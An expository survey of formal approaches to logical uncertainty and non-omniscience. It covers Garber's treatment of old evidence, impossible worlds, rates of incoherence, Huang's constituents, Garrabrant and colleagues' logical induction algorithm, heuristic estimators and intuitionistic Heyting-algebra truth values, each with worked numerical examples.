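Garber came to this problem from a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that a Bayesian can't explain why the anomaly supported the theory. If the evidence e already has probability 1, then P(h given e) = P(h) for every hypothesis h, so old evidence never supports a new theory. Garber replied that what raised Einstein's confidence was the discovery that his theory implied the anomaly. A logically omniscient agent could not make this discovery, because it would know all of a theory's consequences as soon as someone proposed it. Good's rule does not help here, since P(e given h) is already 1 and the rule therefore changes nothing.

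Garber also thought it absurd to treat logical and empirical ignorance so differently. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber pictured a "hand-held calculator" into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, rather than the scientific robot with one language for everything that many Bayesians had pictured. Each sentence entered is an *atom*, which means that the calculator does not use its inner structure. If logical relations matter to the problem, the scientist enlarges the language with a new atom A ⊢ B, read as "A implies B", for any sentences A and B of the original language. Coherence now requires certainty only about tautologies of the enlarged language, so A ⊢ B can have any probability.

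To make the new atoms behave somewhat like implications, Garber adds a single condition based on modus ponens:

P(A and B and (A ⊢ B)) = P(A and (A ⊢ B)).

Garber's condition requires the agent to give probability 0 to the case in which A holds, A implies B (written A ⊢ B), and B fails. This is stricter than Hacking's account, which allows that a person might not have put A and the implication together to conclude B. Garber proves that an agent can satisfy the condition and still be uncertain of every implication except those from a tautology to a contradiction, which must get probability 0. The agent may doubt A ⊢ B even when "not A, or B" is a tautology and so has probability 1. It is then certain that "not A, or B" is true, but not that it is true *as a matter of logic*.

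Garber then shows that discovering that a hypothesis h implies evidence e can support h even when e is old evidence. In his example, e has probability 1, h has probability 0.4, and the implication h ⊢ e has probability 0.4. If "h and (h ⊢ e)" has probability 0.3, learning the implication raises the probability of h to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Other assignments leave the probability of h unchanged or lower it. The probability of h rises exactly when the agent thinks the implication is more likely if h is true than if h is false. Garber admits that he could not find an illuminating description of when an agent should think this.

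The same device can repair the Fermat example, though with a drawback. Let T be the atom q ⊢ p, and suppose the agent gives T probability 0.2 and treats it as independent of q.

| Case | T | not T |
|---|---|---|
| q and p | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| q and not p | 0 | 0.070 |
| not q and p | 0.054 | 0.216 |
| neither | 0.126 | 0.504 |

Each row adds up to the agent's original probability, and q and p are still independent. Learning T removes the whole right-hand column, not just the one cell that contradicts the theorem. P(q) is then 0.020/0.2 = 0.1, as before. P(p) is 0.37, and a pass raises the probability of q to about 0.27.

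But 0.2 was a convenient choice. By the modus ponens condition, "q and T" can't be more probable than "q and p", which has probability 0.03. If the agent had given T a probability of 0.5, learning T would have lowered P(q) to at most 0.03/0.5 = 0.06. An agent that seriously suspects that primes pass the test should not treat p and q as independent, and Garber's method doesn't correct this mistake afterwards. An agent that has never thought of the theorem has no probability for T. Garber allows such an agent to extend its probabilities to new sentences but gives no rule for doing so.

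The modus ponens condition is also too weak to make ⊢ mean implication. Garber notes that it still holds if A ⊢ B means "A and B". On that reading, learning q ⊢ p would make the agent certain that n is prime. Nothing in the calculator distinguishes implication from conjunction, so the scientist has to do so when choosing the probabilities.

### "And" at the edge of a small algebra

In 2004 Gaifman, whose work on full coherence began in the 1960s, proposed a method for reasoners with limited deductive power. It too assigns probabilities only to a limited set of sentences. If the agent treats "and", "or" and "not" in the ordinary way, these sentences form a small Boolean algebra. The probabilities are then an average over the assignments of truth values that the agent still allows, and the conjunction bounds follow as they did for full coherence.

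The bounds can fail when a sentence is equivalent to a conjunction but the agent treats it as a separate atom. Suppose the atoms are "n is divisible by 7", "n is divisible by 11" and "n is divisible by 77". An agent that hasn't noticed how they are related may give them probabilities 1/7, 1/11 and 1/5. The algebra contains the conjunction of the first two, whose probability is at most 1/11. The third atom is arithmetically equivalent to that conjunction, but its probability is more than twice that bound.

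Implications raise the same difficulty in Garber's system. "A implies B, and A implies C" says the same as "A implies B and C", but Garber lists the corresponding equation,

P((A ⊢ B) and (A ⊢ C)) = P(A ⊢ (B and C)),

among the laws that do not follow from his condition. Suppose B and C are old evidence, both with probability 1. The modus ponens condition then holds whatever probabilities the implications have. An agent can give 0.9 to A ⊢ B, 0.9 to A ⊢ C and only 0.1 to A ⊢ (B and C). The conjunction of the first two must get at least 0.8, because that sentence is inside the algebra and the lower bound applies.

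Garber is willing to require this equation too, or any of several similar laws. Each one requires the agent to know another piece of logic, and he warns that adding more leads back towards omniscience. Where to stop is a matter of judgement. It seems modest to expect anyone who understands "and" to follow a law about conjoining two conclusions, but not to expect them to know that every odd prime passes the Fermat test.

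### Impossible worlds

The row "q and not p" in the first Fermat table describes a number that is prime and fails a test that every odd prime passes. Philosophers call such a case an *impossible world*, meaning a way things could not be, though an agent may fail to rule it out. Giving this row a weight of 0.07 is another way to describe the agent's ignorance of the theorem.

If impossible worlds are unrestricted, so that any set of sentences can be exactly the sentences true at some world, then logic places no constraints on the probabilities of sentences. Given any assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 to the sentences, we can build a random world by including each sentence independently with its assigned probability. This defines a probability measure on worlds that gives every sentence its assigned number, so "A and B" could have probability 1 while A has probability 0. A useful theory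 must therefore exclude some impossible worlds, presumably those whose contradictions are easy to spot, and it needs a criterion for what counts as easy. Hacking faces a similar choice about what a person knows, and Garber about which sentences to treat as atoms.

The economists Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, infer which worlds a person has in mind from the person's choices among bets. Each bet pays if at least one sentence on a list is true. They conclude that the person takes A to imply B if adding A to a list that already contains B never makes the bet more attractive. From these judgements, they construct a set of states, or worlds, and identify the states in which the person takes each sentence to be true.

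Their main example is an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Subjects read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 85% of them ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". This violates the upper conjunction bound. Subjects may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", so that if Linda is both, the conjunction is true and "bank teller" is false. Or they may have taken "and" to mean "either". Bets can distinguish these explanations, because someone who reads "and" as "either" sees no gain in adding "bank teller" to a bet on the conjunction.

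A person who realises the mistake can correct it without dropping any state. In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's example, the person now counts "bank teller" as true in the state where Linda fits the conjunction. Suppose that state has weight 0.15 and the state in which she is only a bank teller has weight 0.05. The probability of "bank teller" rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and that of the conjunction stays at 0.15, so the conjunction is no longer more probable than "bank teller".

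Conditioning on the theorem deleted the case in which n is prime and fails the test. In a realisation of this kind, the agent keeps the case and its weight of 0.07 but corrects its description so that n passes. P(q) stays at 0.1 and P(p) becomes 0.37, the best of the outcomes that Good's rule permitted. This correction is right only because the agent had better grounds for its opinion about primes than for its opinion about the test. An agent that had already run the test and seen n fail would have to keep "not p" and reject q.

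Uncertainty about what a sentence means is a separate matter, although its formal treatment looks similar. *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (Bjorndahl 2025) represents the meaning of a sentence as a set of states, which can vary from state to state. A sentence is true at a state if its meaning there includes that state, and A implies B at a state if A's meaning there is a subset of B's. The implication can therefore be true at some states and false at others, like one of Garber's atoms, and it satisfies his modus ponens condition.

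Bjorndahl shows that in this system "A and B" is true at exactly the states where both are true, so the probabilities of sentences obey the conjunction bounds. The law missing from Garber's list also holds, because a set lies inside two others exactly when it lies inside their overlap. A second measure of support, the probability that the evidence implies a sentence given that the evidence is true, is not additive. In Bjorndahl's example, a friend reports that a fair coin landed heads, but the friend might be someone who always says "heads". After the report, heads has probability 0.8, but the probability that the report implies heads is 0.6. The probability that it implies tails is 0, so the two do not add up to 1. The system does not help with uncertainty about a digit of π, because if two sentences have fixed meanings, one implies the other at every state or at none, and the implication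 has probability 1 or 0.

### The objection from de Finetti's game

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane reject the move to a smaller domain. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), they restate a case they made in 2012. They begin with Savage's challenge, which they take to be how to represent uncertainty so that an agent can learn just by thinking or computing, and identify two existing strategies for meeting it.

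One strategy relaxes the requirement that the sentences with probabilities form a full algebra. But de Finetti's betting game never imposed this requirement, and an agent in it may price as few tickets as it likes. If the agent prices only the ticket on "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7", at 0.1, a bettor who has computed the digit can still exploit that price. Hacking would reply that the loss is certain only to someone who knows the digit.

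The second strategy uses what Good called the statistician's stooge, an assistant who sees all the data and passes on only part of it. The assistant might tell the agent that the bet is on a digit of some number, but not which number. A probability of 0.1 would then be coherent. But the agent knows that the number is π, so Seidenfeld and colleagues object that this breaks the rule of using one's total evidence.

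Their own proposal keeps the strict definition of coherence, under which agents who are unsure of mathematics are incoherent. It measures how incoherent they are by a *rate of incoherence*, the loss that a bettor can force on the agent relative to the size of the bets. The earlier Dutch book on A, B and "A and B" guaranteed a gain of 0.1 from three tickets that pay 1 each, or about 0.033 per unit of face value. A coherent agent has a rate of 0, and an incoherent agent can try to lower its rate.

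An agent's rate depends on the scale against which its loss is measured, and the natural scales give odd results for sentences that arithmetic settles. Measured against total face value, an agent that prices all ten digits at 0.1 has a rate of 0.9, since a bettor can buy the ticket on the correct digit for 0.1. An agent that prices all ten at 0.5 has a rate of only 0.5, although its prices add up to 5. Measured against the most that the agent could lose on its bets, every price strictly between 0 and 1 gets the worst possible rate, because the bettor can win that whole amount. Pricing every digit at 0.1 seems reasonable, but neither scale gives it a better rate than pricing every digit at 0.5. For many other sets of prices, such as 0.3 on one digit and less on the rest, the agent cannot work out its rate on the first scale without computing the digit it is unsure about.

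### Huang's probabilities on constituents

*On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) leaves room for doubt without restricting the language, so every sentence of first-order logic can have a probability. The doubt comes from using a list of cases, some of which are contradictory. These cases are *constituents*, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka devised as complete descriptions of the kinds of things that exist, up to a fixed depth of nested "for all" and "there is".

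Huang gives an example with a single relation, x < y, and two levels of nesting. A thing x either stands in the relation to itself or does not. A second thing y can be related to x and to itself in eight ways, and for each way, such a y either exists or does not. That makes 2 × 2^8 = 512 kinds of thing. A constituent states, for each kind, whether anything of that kind exists, so there are 2^512 constituents. Any two are incompatible, and every sentence of this depth is equivalent to a disjunction of constituents. The probability of the sentence is the sum of the weights of the constituents in its disjunction.

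Some constituents are contradictory. One of them describes a world where everything is of a single kind, in which x < x is false but there is some y for which y < y is true. That y would have to be of a different kind, so nothing fits the description. This contradiction is easy to see, but others become apparent only at greater depths, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a constituent is contradictory. Huang calls an agent *reasonable* if, roughly, it gives nonzero weight to every possibility it has been unable to refute. A reasonable agent may therefore give weight to impossible worlds. In the tree of Hutter and colleagues, by contrast, every contradictory branch has weight 0 from the start.

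Equivalent sentences can therefore have different probabilities. The disjunction for a logically valid sentence must contain every consistent constituent but may leave out contradictory ones. If the agent puts a weight of 0.05 on contradictory constituents that the disjunction omits, the valid sentence has probability 0.95, while the disjunction of all constituents has probability 1. Huang points out that requiring the two to agree would be circular, because the agent would need a theorem prover before it could assign the probabilities that are meant to guide its search for proofs. At a fixed depth, the conjunction bounds still hold, because different constituents exclude each other and "A and B" reduces to the constituents that A and B share.

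In *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, Huang (2020) arranges the constituents in a tree where each branches into more detailed descriptions at the next depth. Hintikka showed that every contradictory constituent has some depth at which all its more detailed versions fail a simple mechanical check for consistency. By searching deeper, the agent can therefore eventually discover any given contradiction and move the weight elsewhere, but it has no general way to tell in advance how deep it must look.

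The number of constituents grows faster than exponentially with depth, so no computer could store the weights even for small problems. Huang presents the 2019 construction as a thought experiment and suggests shortening the list of constituents by treating some combinations of properties as indistinguishable. A prover built on the shorter list could no longer prove every theorem.

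## Logical induction: coherence reached in the limit

Hacking's agent tightens its probabilities when it learns an implication, and Huang's agent moves weight off a description when it finds a contradiction in it. Neither rule determines what probabilities an agent should assign before it makes such a discovery. For example, an agent could give "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" a probability of 0.97 and keep it there until the computation ended, without violating any logical relation it had found.

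In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the *logical induction criterion*, which applies to an agent's whole history of probabilities. The probabilities may be incoherent on any particular day, as long as no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

### From limits to lists

Coherence in the limit is a weak demand by itself. A program can give a theorem any probability it likes until it finds the proof, then switch to 1, and the limit will be correct. *Inductive Coherence* therefore asks for good probabilities along whole lists of sentences. A list is *quickly computable* if a program prints its nth sentence within a time polynomial in n (at most some fixed power of n, such as n³, times a constant). Let Mₙ(A) be the probability of A after n rounds of computation. The program that produces these probabilities is *inductively coherent* if three conditions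 hold for all quickly computable lists:

1. Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
2. If each sentence Aₙ provably implies the next, then Mₙ(Aₙ) converges.
3. If for each n it is provable that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, then Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) tends to 1.

If every Aₙ is a theorem, we can put ⊥ in the other two places, and the third condition makes Mₙ(Aₙ) tend to 1. This holds even if the proofs grow so fast that the program is always far from finding the next one. The conditions also imply coherence in the limit, because a list may repeat the same sentence forever.

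A less obvious consequence is that if at most one sentence in a list A₁, A₂, … is true, the probability of Aₙ tends to 0. Let Sₙ be "at least one of the first n sentences is true". Each Sₙ implies the next, so the probability of Sₙ converges to some number p, and the probability of "not Sₙ" converges to 1 − p. Exactly one of Sₙ₋₁, Aₙ and "not Sₙ" is true, so the probability of Aₙ must tend to 1 − p − (1 − p) = 0.

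Inductive coherence was earlier called *uniform coherence*. Coherence in the limit allows each theorem's probability to stay low until that theorem is proved, while inductive coherence requires a single day after which every further theorem on the list has a high probability by the time its turn comes. But it does not determine how to divide probability among sentences that exclude each other. A program could satisfy it and still give 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to three possible outputs of a computation forever, even if each output occurs a third of the time. Logical induction implies inductive coherence and also handles such frequencies.

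### Proofs, prices and traders

On each day n, a *deductive process* outputs a finite set of sentences Dₙ, which grows with n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A *market* is a program that gives each sentence A a price Pₙ(A) between 0 and 1 on day n, which we read as the agent's probability for A. A share in A is worth 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise.

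The possible cases on day n are the *worlds consistent with Dₙ*. Each is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that treats "and", "or" and "not" in the ordinary way and makes everything in Dₙ true. A sentence that begins with a quantifier counts as an atom, so many of these worlds contain contradictions that the deductive process has not yet exposed. These contradictory worlds are impossible worlds of the kind discussed in the previous section, with a definite rule for excluding them: a world is ruled out if it violates propositional logic or makes false any sentence the process has proved so far.

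A *trader* is a program that, on each day n, writes an order in time polynomial in n. The order gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices. Traders may buy fractions of a share and sell shares they don't own.

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.90, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 0.05 and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 0.98. It pays 3.60 and receives 1.13, for a net cost of 2.47. Its net worth in a given world depends on which of these sentences are true there.

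| World | Value of its shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach true | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.53 |
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach false | 4 | 1.53 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach true | −3 − 1 = −4 | −6.47 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach false | −3 | −5.47 |

Once the deductive process has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, the last two rows disappear. The trader is then at least 0.53 ahead, although Goldbach's conjecture is still undecided.

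The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over every day n and every world consistent with Dₙ, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's net worth could be as low as −4.5 on day 9, but no lower on any day. From day 10 on, it is positive and rises by 0.5 a day without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

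A trader can profit even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten of B at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once the process proves "A or B", the shares are worth at least 10 in every remaining world. The criterion therefore constrains the prices of formally independent sentences too.

A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This is much weaker than ruling out Dutch books, because someone who has computed a digit of π can still profit from an agent that has not. The criterion rules out only polynomial-time methods that keep producing such gains.

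### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every deductive process has a logical inductor, and they gave an algorithm that constructs it. The algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices they cannot exploit.

1. *List the traders.* The algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n it runs the program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid order by then, it does not trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
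2. *Cap their budgets.* For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that can never lose more than b. It works out the worst loss from the day's order in any world consistent with Dₙ, and scales the order down if the copy could not afford that loss. If the original trader's losses have already reached b in such a world, the copy stops trading for good.
3. *Merge them into one firm.* The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and the firm's order is the weighted sum of all the copies' orders. Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day.
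4. *Set the prices.* The algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's order gains at most 2^(−n) in any world.

The fourth step depends on a fixed point. A rule adjusts each sentence's price by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell. If the result is below 0 or above 1, the rule resets it to 0 or 1 respectively. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. At such a point, the firm trades a sentence only if it is buying at a price of 1 or selling at a price of 0, and neither trade can make money. These ideal prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches lists of fractions until it finds a list that is close enough.

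Suppose the market has one sentence and the firm only two traders. At price p, trader 1 orders 0.9 − p shares with weight 1/4, and trader 2 orders 0.3 − p shares with weight 1/8. (A negative order is a sale.) The firm's order is

(0.9 − p)/4 + (0.3 − p)/8,

which is zero at p = 0.7. Trader 1's part of the order is to buy 0.05 shares and trader 2's is to sell 0.05. If the sentence turns out to be true, trader 1 gains and trader 2 loses, so trader 2 has less to spend on later disagreements. The market learns through these transfers of money.

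Without continuity, there might be no suitable price. Let X be the sentence "the price of X today is below 0.5", which can be written in arithmetic. A trader that buys X whenever its price is below 0.5 and sells it otherwise trades at every price. A continuous order that changes from buying to selling must be zero at some price, and the price can be set there.

To see why no trader exploits the resulting market, suppose that one did. Its losses would have some limit b, so its copy with a budget larger than b would make the same trades, except on the days before it joined the firm. The copy's gains would have no limit. The other copies can lose the firm at most 2 in total, the sum of each budget times its weight, so the firm's gains would also have no limit. But the fourth step limits the firm's total gain to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

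### What follows from the criterion

The theorems about logical inductors have similar proofs, each describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property being proved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the general argument. If an efficient method can identify a pattern in logic and the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the method to make money.

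Every sentence's price converges. If the price of A kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 0.2 per cycle without ever holding more than one share.

The limiting prices are coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day at a profit of 0.1. Similar trades force the limiting price of "A or B" to equal the sum of the prices of A and B when the two sentences are incompatible. By the representation theorem, the limiting prices define a probability measure over completions of the axioms, as does Demski's prior.

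The limiting prices are also non-dogmatic, since the price of every formally independent sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence tended to 0, a trader could spend 0.50 on a share when the price fell below 1/2, another 0.25 on a share when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would never spend more than 1 in total but could accumulate any number of shares, and there would always be a world in which they all paid out. Some infinite sets of sentences also have a positive limiting probability of being true together. If the deductive process uses only pure logic, the axioms of ZFC are one such set, provided that ZFC is consistent.

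The main advantage of logical induction over Demski's approximations is that it gives guarantees about probabilities before the limit. If a polynomial-time program lists theorems A₁, A₂, …, then Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and PA can prove this for each input by running the program, but can't prove it in general. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, so for large enough n the inductor gives it a probability near 1 by day n, although the proof may not appear for billions of days. The separate probabilities of the three outputs also come to add up to about 1, even before the inductor has identified the correct output.

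Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. But the inductor's speed is measured in days, and computing the prices for day n may take longer than proving the nth theorem directly. The inductor saves time only on lists of theorems whose proofs grow faster than its own running time.

### The digits of π again

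The nth digit of π is a poor test of whether an inductor can be uncertain, because a program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n. The same program can list the true sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is d", so an inductor gives the correct digit a probability near 1 by day n.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use much later digits. Their nth sentence states that digit number Ack(n, n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function. Ack(3, 3) is only 61, but Ack(4, 4) has too many digits to write down. The sentences are still short because they only have to define the function.

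A list of sentences is *pseudorandom with frequency p* for a given inductor if every efficient method of selecting sentences from it, including methods that use the market's prices, ends up with a proportion p of truths. On any such list, Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to p. If the prices were often below p by some fixed margin, a trader could buy then and wait for the results before buying more. A fraction p of its shares would pay out, and each would have cost less than p.

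If the Ackermann digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, with each digit appearing a tenth of the time, the inductor's probability for "this digit is a 7" approaches 1/10 along the list. The probability of each sentence later moves to 0 or 1, when the deductive process reaches it. The theorem justifies the natural answer of 1/10, but only under an unproved assumption about π. It also doesn't determine a probability for one digit considered alone, because the 1/10 comes from the digit's place on a list of similar questions.

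An agent's probabilities can be sensible even if they do not match the proportion of sentences that turn out to be true. Suppose a list consists of blocks of 1, 10, 100, … sentences, and each block has its own unpredictable digit. All the sentences in a block are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. Each sentence should get a probability of 1/2. But if the block of a million is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far will be true when it ends. If the next block, of ten million, is false, that proportion will fall to at most 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version of their theorem that covers such lists, and the probabilities of an inductor that cannot predict the digits do approach 1/2.

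### Conjunctions on a given day and in the long run

A logical inductor can violate the conjunction bounds on any particular day. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met, so we could set the prices of A, B and "A and B" to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor. The algorithm also gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences each day. If A and B both have a price of 0.9 and "A and B" hasn't been assigned a price yet, its default price of 0 is 0.8 below the lower bound. For the same reason, infinitely many tautologies have a price of 0 on any given day.

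Over time, however, the violations shrink on every list that an efficient program can produce. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for linear inequalities in general. Suppose an efficient program writes down one inequality a day, with coefficients that stay within a fixed limit, and each inequality holds between the truth values of its sentences in every world consistent with the axioms. Then the amount by which the prices on day n violate the nth inequality tends to 0.

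The conjunction bounds are inequalities of this kind. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the value of "A and B" is never less than the value of A plus the value of B minus 1, and never more than either value. So for any two efficiently computable lists there are errors εₙ that tend to 0, such that

Pₙ(Aₙ) + Pₙ(Bₙ) − 1 − εₙ ≤ Pₙ(Aₙ and Bₙ) ≤ min(Pₙ(Aₙ), Pₙ(Bₙ)) + εₙ.

The trader that enforces the lower bound uses the Dutch book described at the start, which gains at least 0.1 each time. The trader need not wait for a proof, because "and" already works correctly in every world in the test.

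The theorem also covers conjunctions that are not written as conjunctions, which Garber's and Gaifman's small algebras could miss. Let N be the output of a slow program, and suppose the market prices "N is divisible by 11" at 1/11 and "N is divisible by 77" at 1/5. A trader can buy the first and sell the second. Once the deductive process has proved that the second implies the first, the trader is ahead by at least 1/5 − 1/11, or about 0.11. If the same mispricing keeps recurring for new values of N, the trader's profits grow without bound. The errors must therefore shrink, even if each proof comes long after the trade.

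The algorithm's construction limits how much any one trader can gain. The firm never gains more than 1, and the other copies never lose the firm more than 2 in total, so the copy of trader k with budget b gains at most 3 × 2^(k+b). If the trader that enforces the lower bound is number 100 on the list and needs a budget of 1, this limit is about 8 × 10^30. If it gains 0.1 a day, it could exploit the same violation on nearly 10^32 days before reaching the limit. Real markets of this kind might do far better, but the construction guarantees only this limit.

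### The costs

Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and do not intend the algorithm for practical use. To test one list of prices, the algorithm checks all 2^m ways of assigning true and false to the m sentences that the firm might trade, including inconsistent ones. It tests one list after another until one works, and the firm includes more traders each day.

No program can give a useful general bound on how long convergence takes, either. Suppose a program could take any sentence and margin and compute a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and the other, across all margins, for a price that is still too low after the computed day. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its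 limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in PA, so no program can compute these days.

The algorithm also cannot focus its computation on a particular question. It works through its list of traders in the same order whatever anyone wants to know, whereas a mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture can concentrate on sentences that might imply or refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program might allocate computing time, using a partly trained inductor to estimate which facts are related, but they describe this idea as speculative.

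Even when the inductor's price is good, it doesn't come with a reason that a person could use. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that how their inductor updates its beliefs "is not very transparent". This limits how much logical induction can help with Garber's puzzle about Einstein and Mercury. As new traders join the firm, the inductor finds patterns in old data that it had missed, so old evidence can start to matter. But it finds them by trying every efficient method in turn, which explains little about how a scientist arrives at a new theory.

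### Decisions and arguments

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a related idea to decision-making. An agent faces a series of decision problems, and competing hypotheses recommend options and promise rewards. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the promised rewards. Such agents learn to value a bet on a pseudorandom digit at its average payoff. The theory connects logical uncertainty to action, but its agents also need long experience.

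Research on *heuristic estimators* aims to estimate quantities without relying on a track record. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced the concept in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns an estimate that further arguments can revise. It treats quantities as independent until an argument shows a connection between them.

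For example, if n is near 10^100, n and n + 2 each have a probability of about 1/230 of being prime. If we presume independence, the probability that both are prime is about 1/52,900. We then notice that if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 1/26,450. Considering divisibility by 3, 5 and so on changes the estimate again. We can give a reason for each change, and none requires a history of bets on similar numbers.

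Someone could push an estimate in either direction by choosing which arguments to present. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list coherence properties that a good estimator should have and report that no existing candidate satisfies them all. They leave open whether any estimator can accept the sound uses of the presumption of independence without also accepting spurious arguments. By contrast, logical induction has an algorithm with proven guarantees, but these concern only its long-run behavior.

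## Truth values in a Heyting algebra: recording what has been established

A probability of 0.98 for Goldbach's conjecture summarises an agent's confidence, but leaves out what the agent has established so far and what would settle the question. Algebraic truth values record both. The value of a sentence is the set of states of knowledge in which someone has established it. The value of "A and B" is the intersection of the values of A and B, so those two values determine it, whereas the probabilities of A and B generally only limit the probability of "A and B" to a range.

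These values go with *intuitionistic logic*, which grew out of L. E. J. Brouwer's view that a mathematical statement is true when we have a proof of it. Artemov and Protopopescu (2014), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, give the standard account of its connectives, which bears the names of Brouwer, Arend Heyting and Andrey Kolmogorov:

- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
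- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B.
- A proof of "A implies B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- "Not A" means that A implies a contradiction.

On this account, nobody can yet assert "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is not", because nobody has a proof or a refutation. But intuitionists usually accept "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7 or it is not", because we know how to run a computation that would prove one or the other.

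### A frame with three stages

Kripke (1965) gave intuitionistic logic a semantics that fits this picture and proved that the logic is complete for it. A *Kripke frame* is a set of stages of inquiry, ordered by which stages can lead to which. Whatever holds at a stage also holds at every stage reachable from it.

Let p be Goldbach's conjecture and q be "some even number above 2 is not a sum of two primes". Inquiry may lead from the present stage r to stage a, where someone has proved p, or to stage b, where someone has found a counterexample and so proved q.

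```
   a  (p holds)       b  (q holds)
          \            /
           \          /
            r  (neither holds)
```

The value of a sentence is the set of stages at which it holds. Each value is *upward-closed*, meaning that if it contains a stage, it also contains every stage reachable from that stage. A value that contains r must therefore contain a and b too, which leaves five possible values: the empty set, {a}, {b}, {a,b} and {r,a,b}. The whole frame {r,a,b} is full truth, since a sentence with that value already holds at r.

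"A and B" holds at the stages where both hold, and "A or B" holds at the stages where at least one does. "A implies B" holds at a stage if B holds whenever A does, at that stage and at every stage reachable from it. "Not A" holds at a stage if A doesn't hold there or at any stage reachable from it.

| Sentence | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | empty | no stage has both |
| not p | {b} | a proof of p is still reachable from r |
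| p or not p | {a,b} | neither holds at r |
| not (p or not p) | empty | every stage is, or leads to, a or b |
| p implies p | {r,a,b} | p holds wherever p holds |

The formula "p or not p" is not fully true, because it does not hold at the present stage. It is not false either. Its negation has the empty value, so its double negation is fully true. This is an instance of Valery Glivenko's theorem that a formula of propositional logic is a classical tautology exactly when its double negation is provable in intuitionistic logic.

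The frame has no branch on which nobody ever settles the conjecture. To leave a question open forever, a frame needs an endless sequence of stages, with a proof of p still reachable from each. A final stage c where neither p nor q holds would not work, because p would hold at no stage reachable from c, and so "not p" would hold at c.

### Heyting algebras and open sets

The five values form a *Heyting algebra*. Bumpus and Kocsis (2021), in *Degree of Satisfiability in Heyting Algebras*, define one as a collection of elements with a top, a bottom, meets and joins, in which meets distribute over joins as intersections distribute over unions. In addition, for any elements x and y there must be a greatest element whose meet with x lies below y. This element is x → y, the value of "x implies y", and ¬x is short for x → ⊥, where ⊥ is the bottom. *Possibility Semantics* (2024) states the same requirement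 as an equivalence:

x ∧ z ≤ y if and only if z ≤ x → y.

To calculate {a} → {b} in the example, we look for the elements whose overlap with {a} lies inside {b}. Only the empty set and {b} qualify, so the answer is the larger of the two, {b}. Replacing {b} with the empty set gives ¬{a}, which is also {b}, as in the table. For {a} → {a}, every element qualifies, so the answer is the whole frame. In a Boolean algebra x → y always equals ¬x ∨ y, but here ¬{a} ∨ {a} is only {a,b}, so implication has to be defined as a separate operation.

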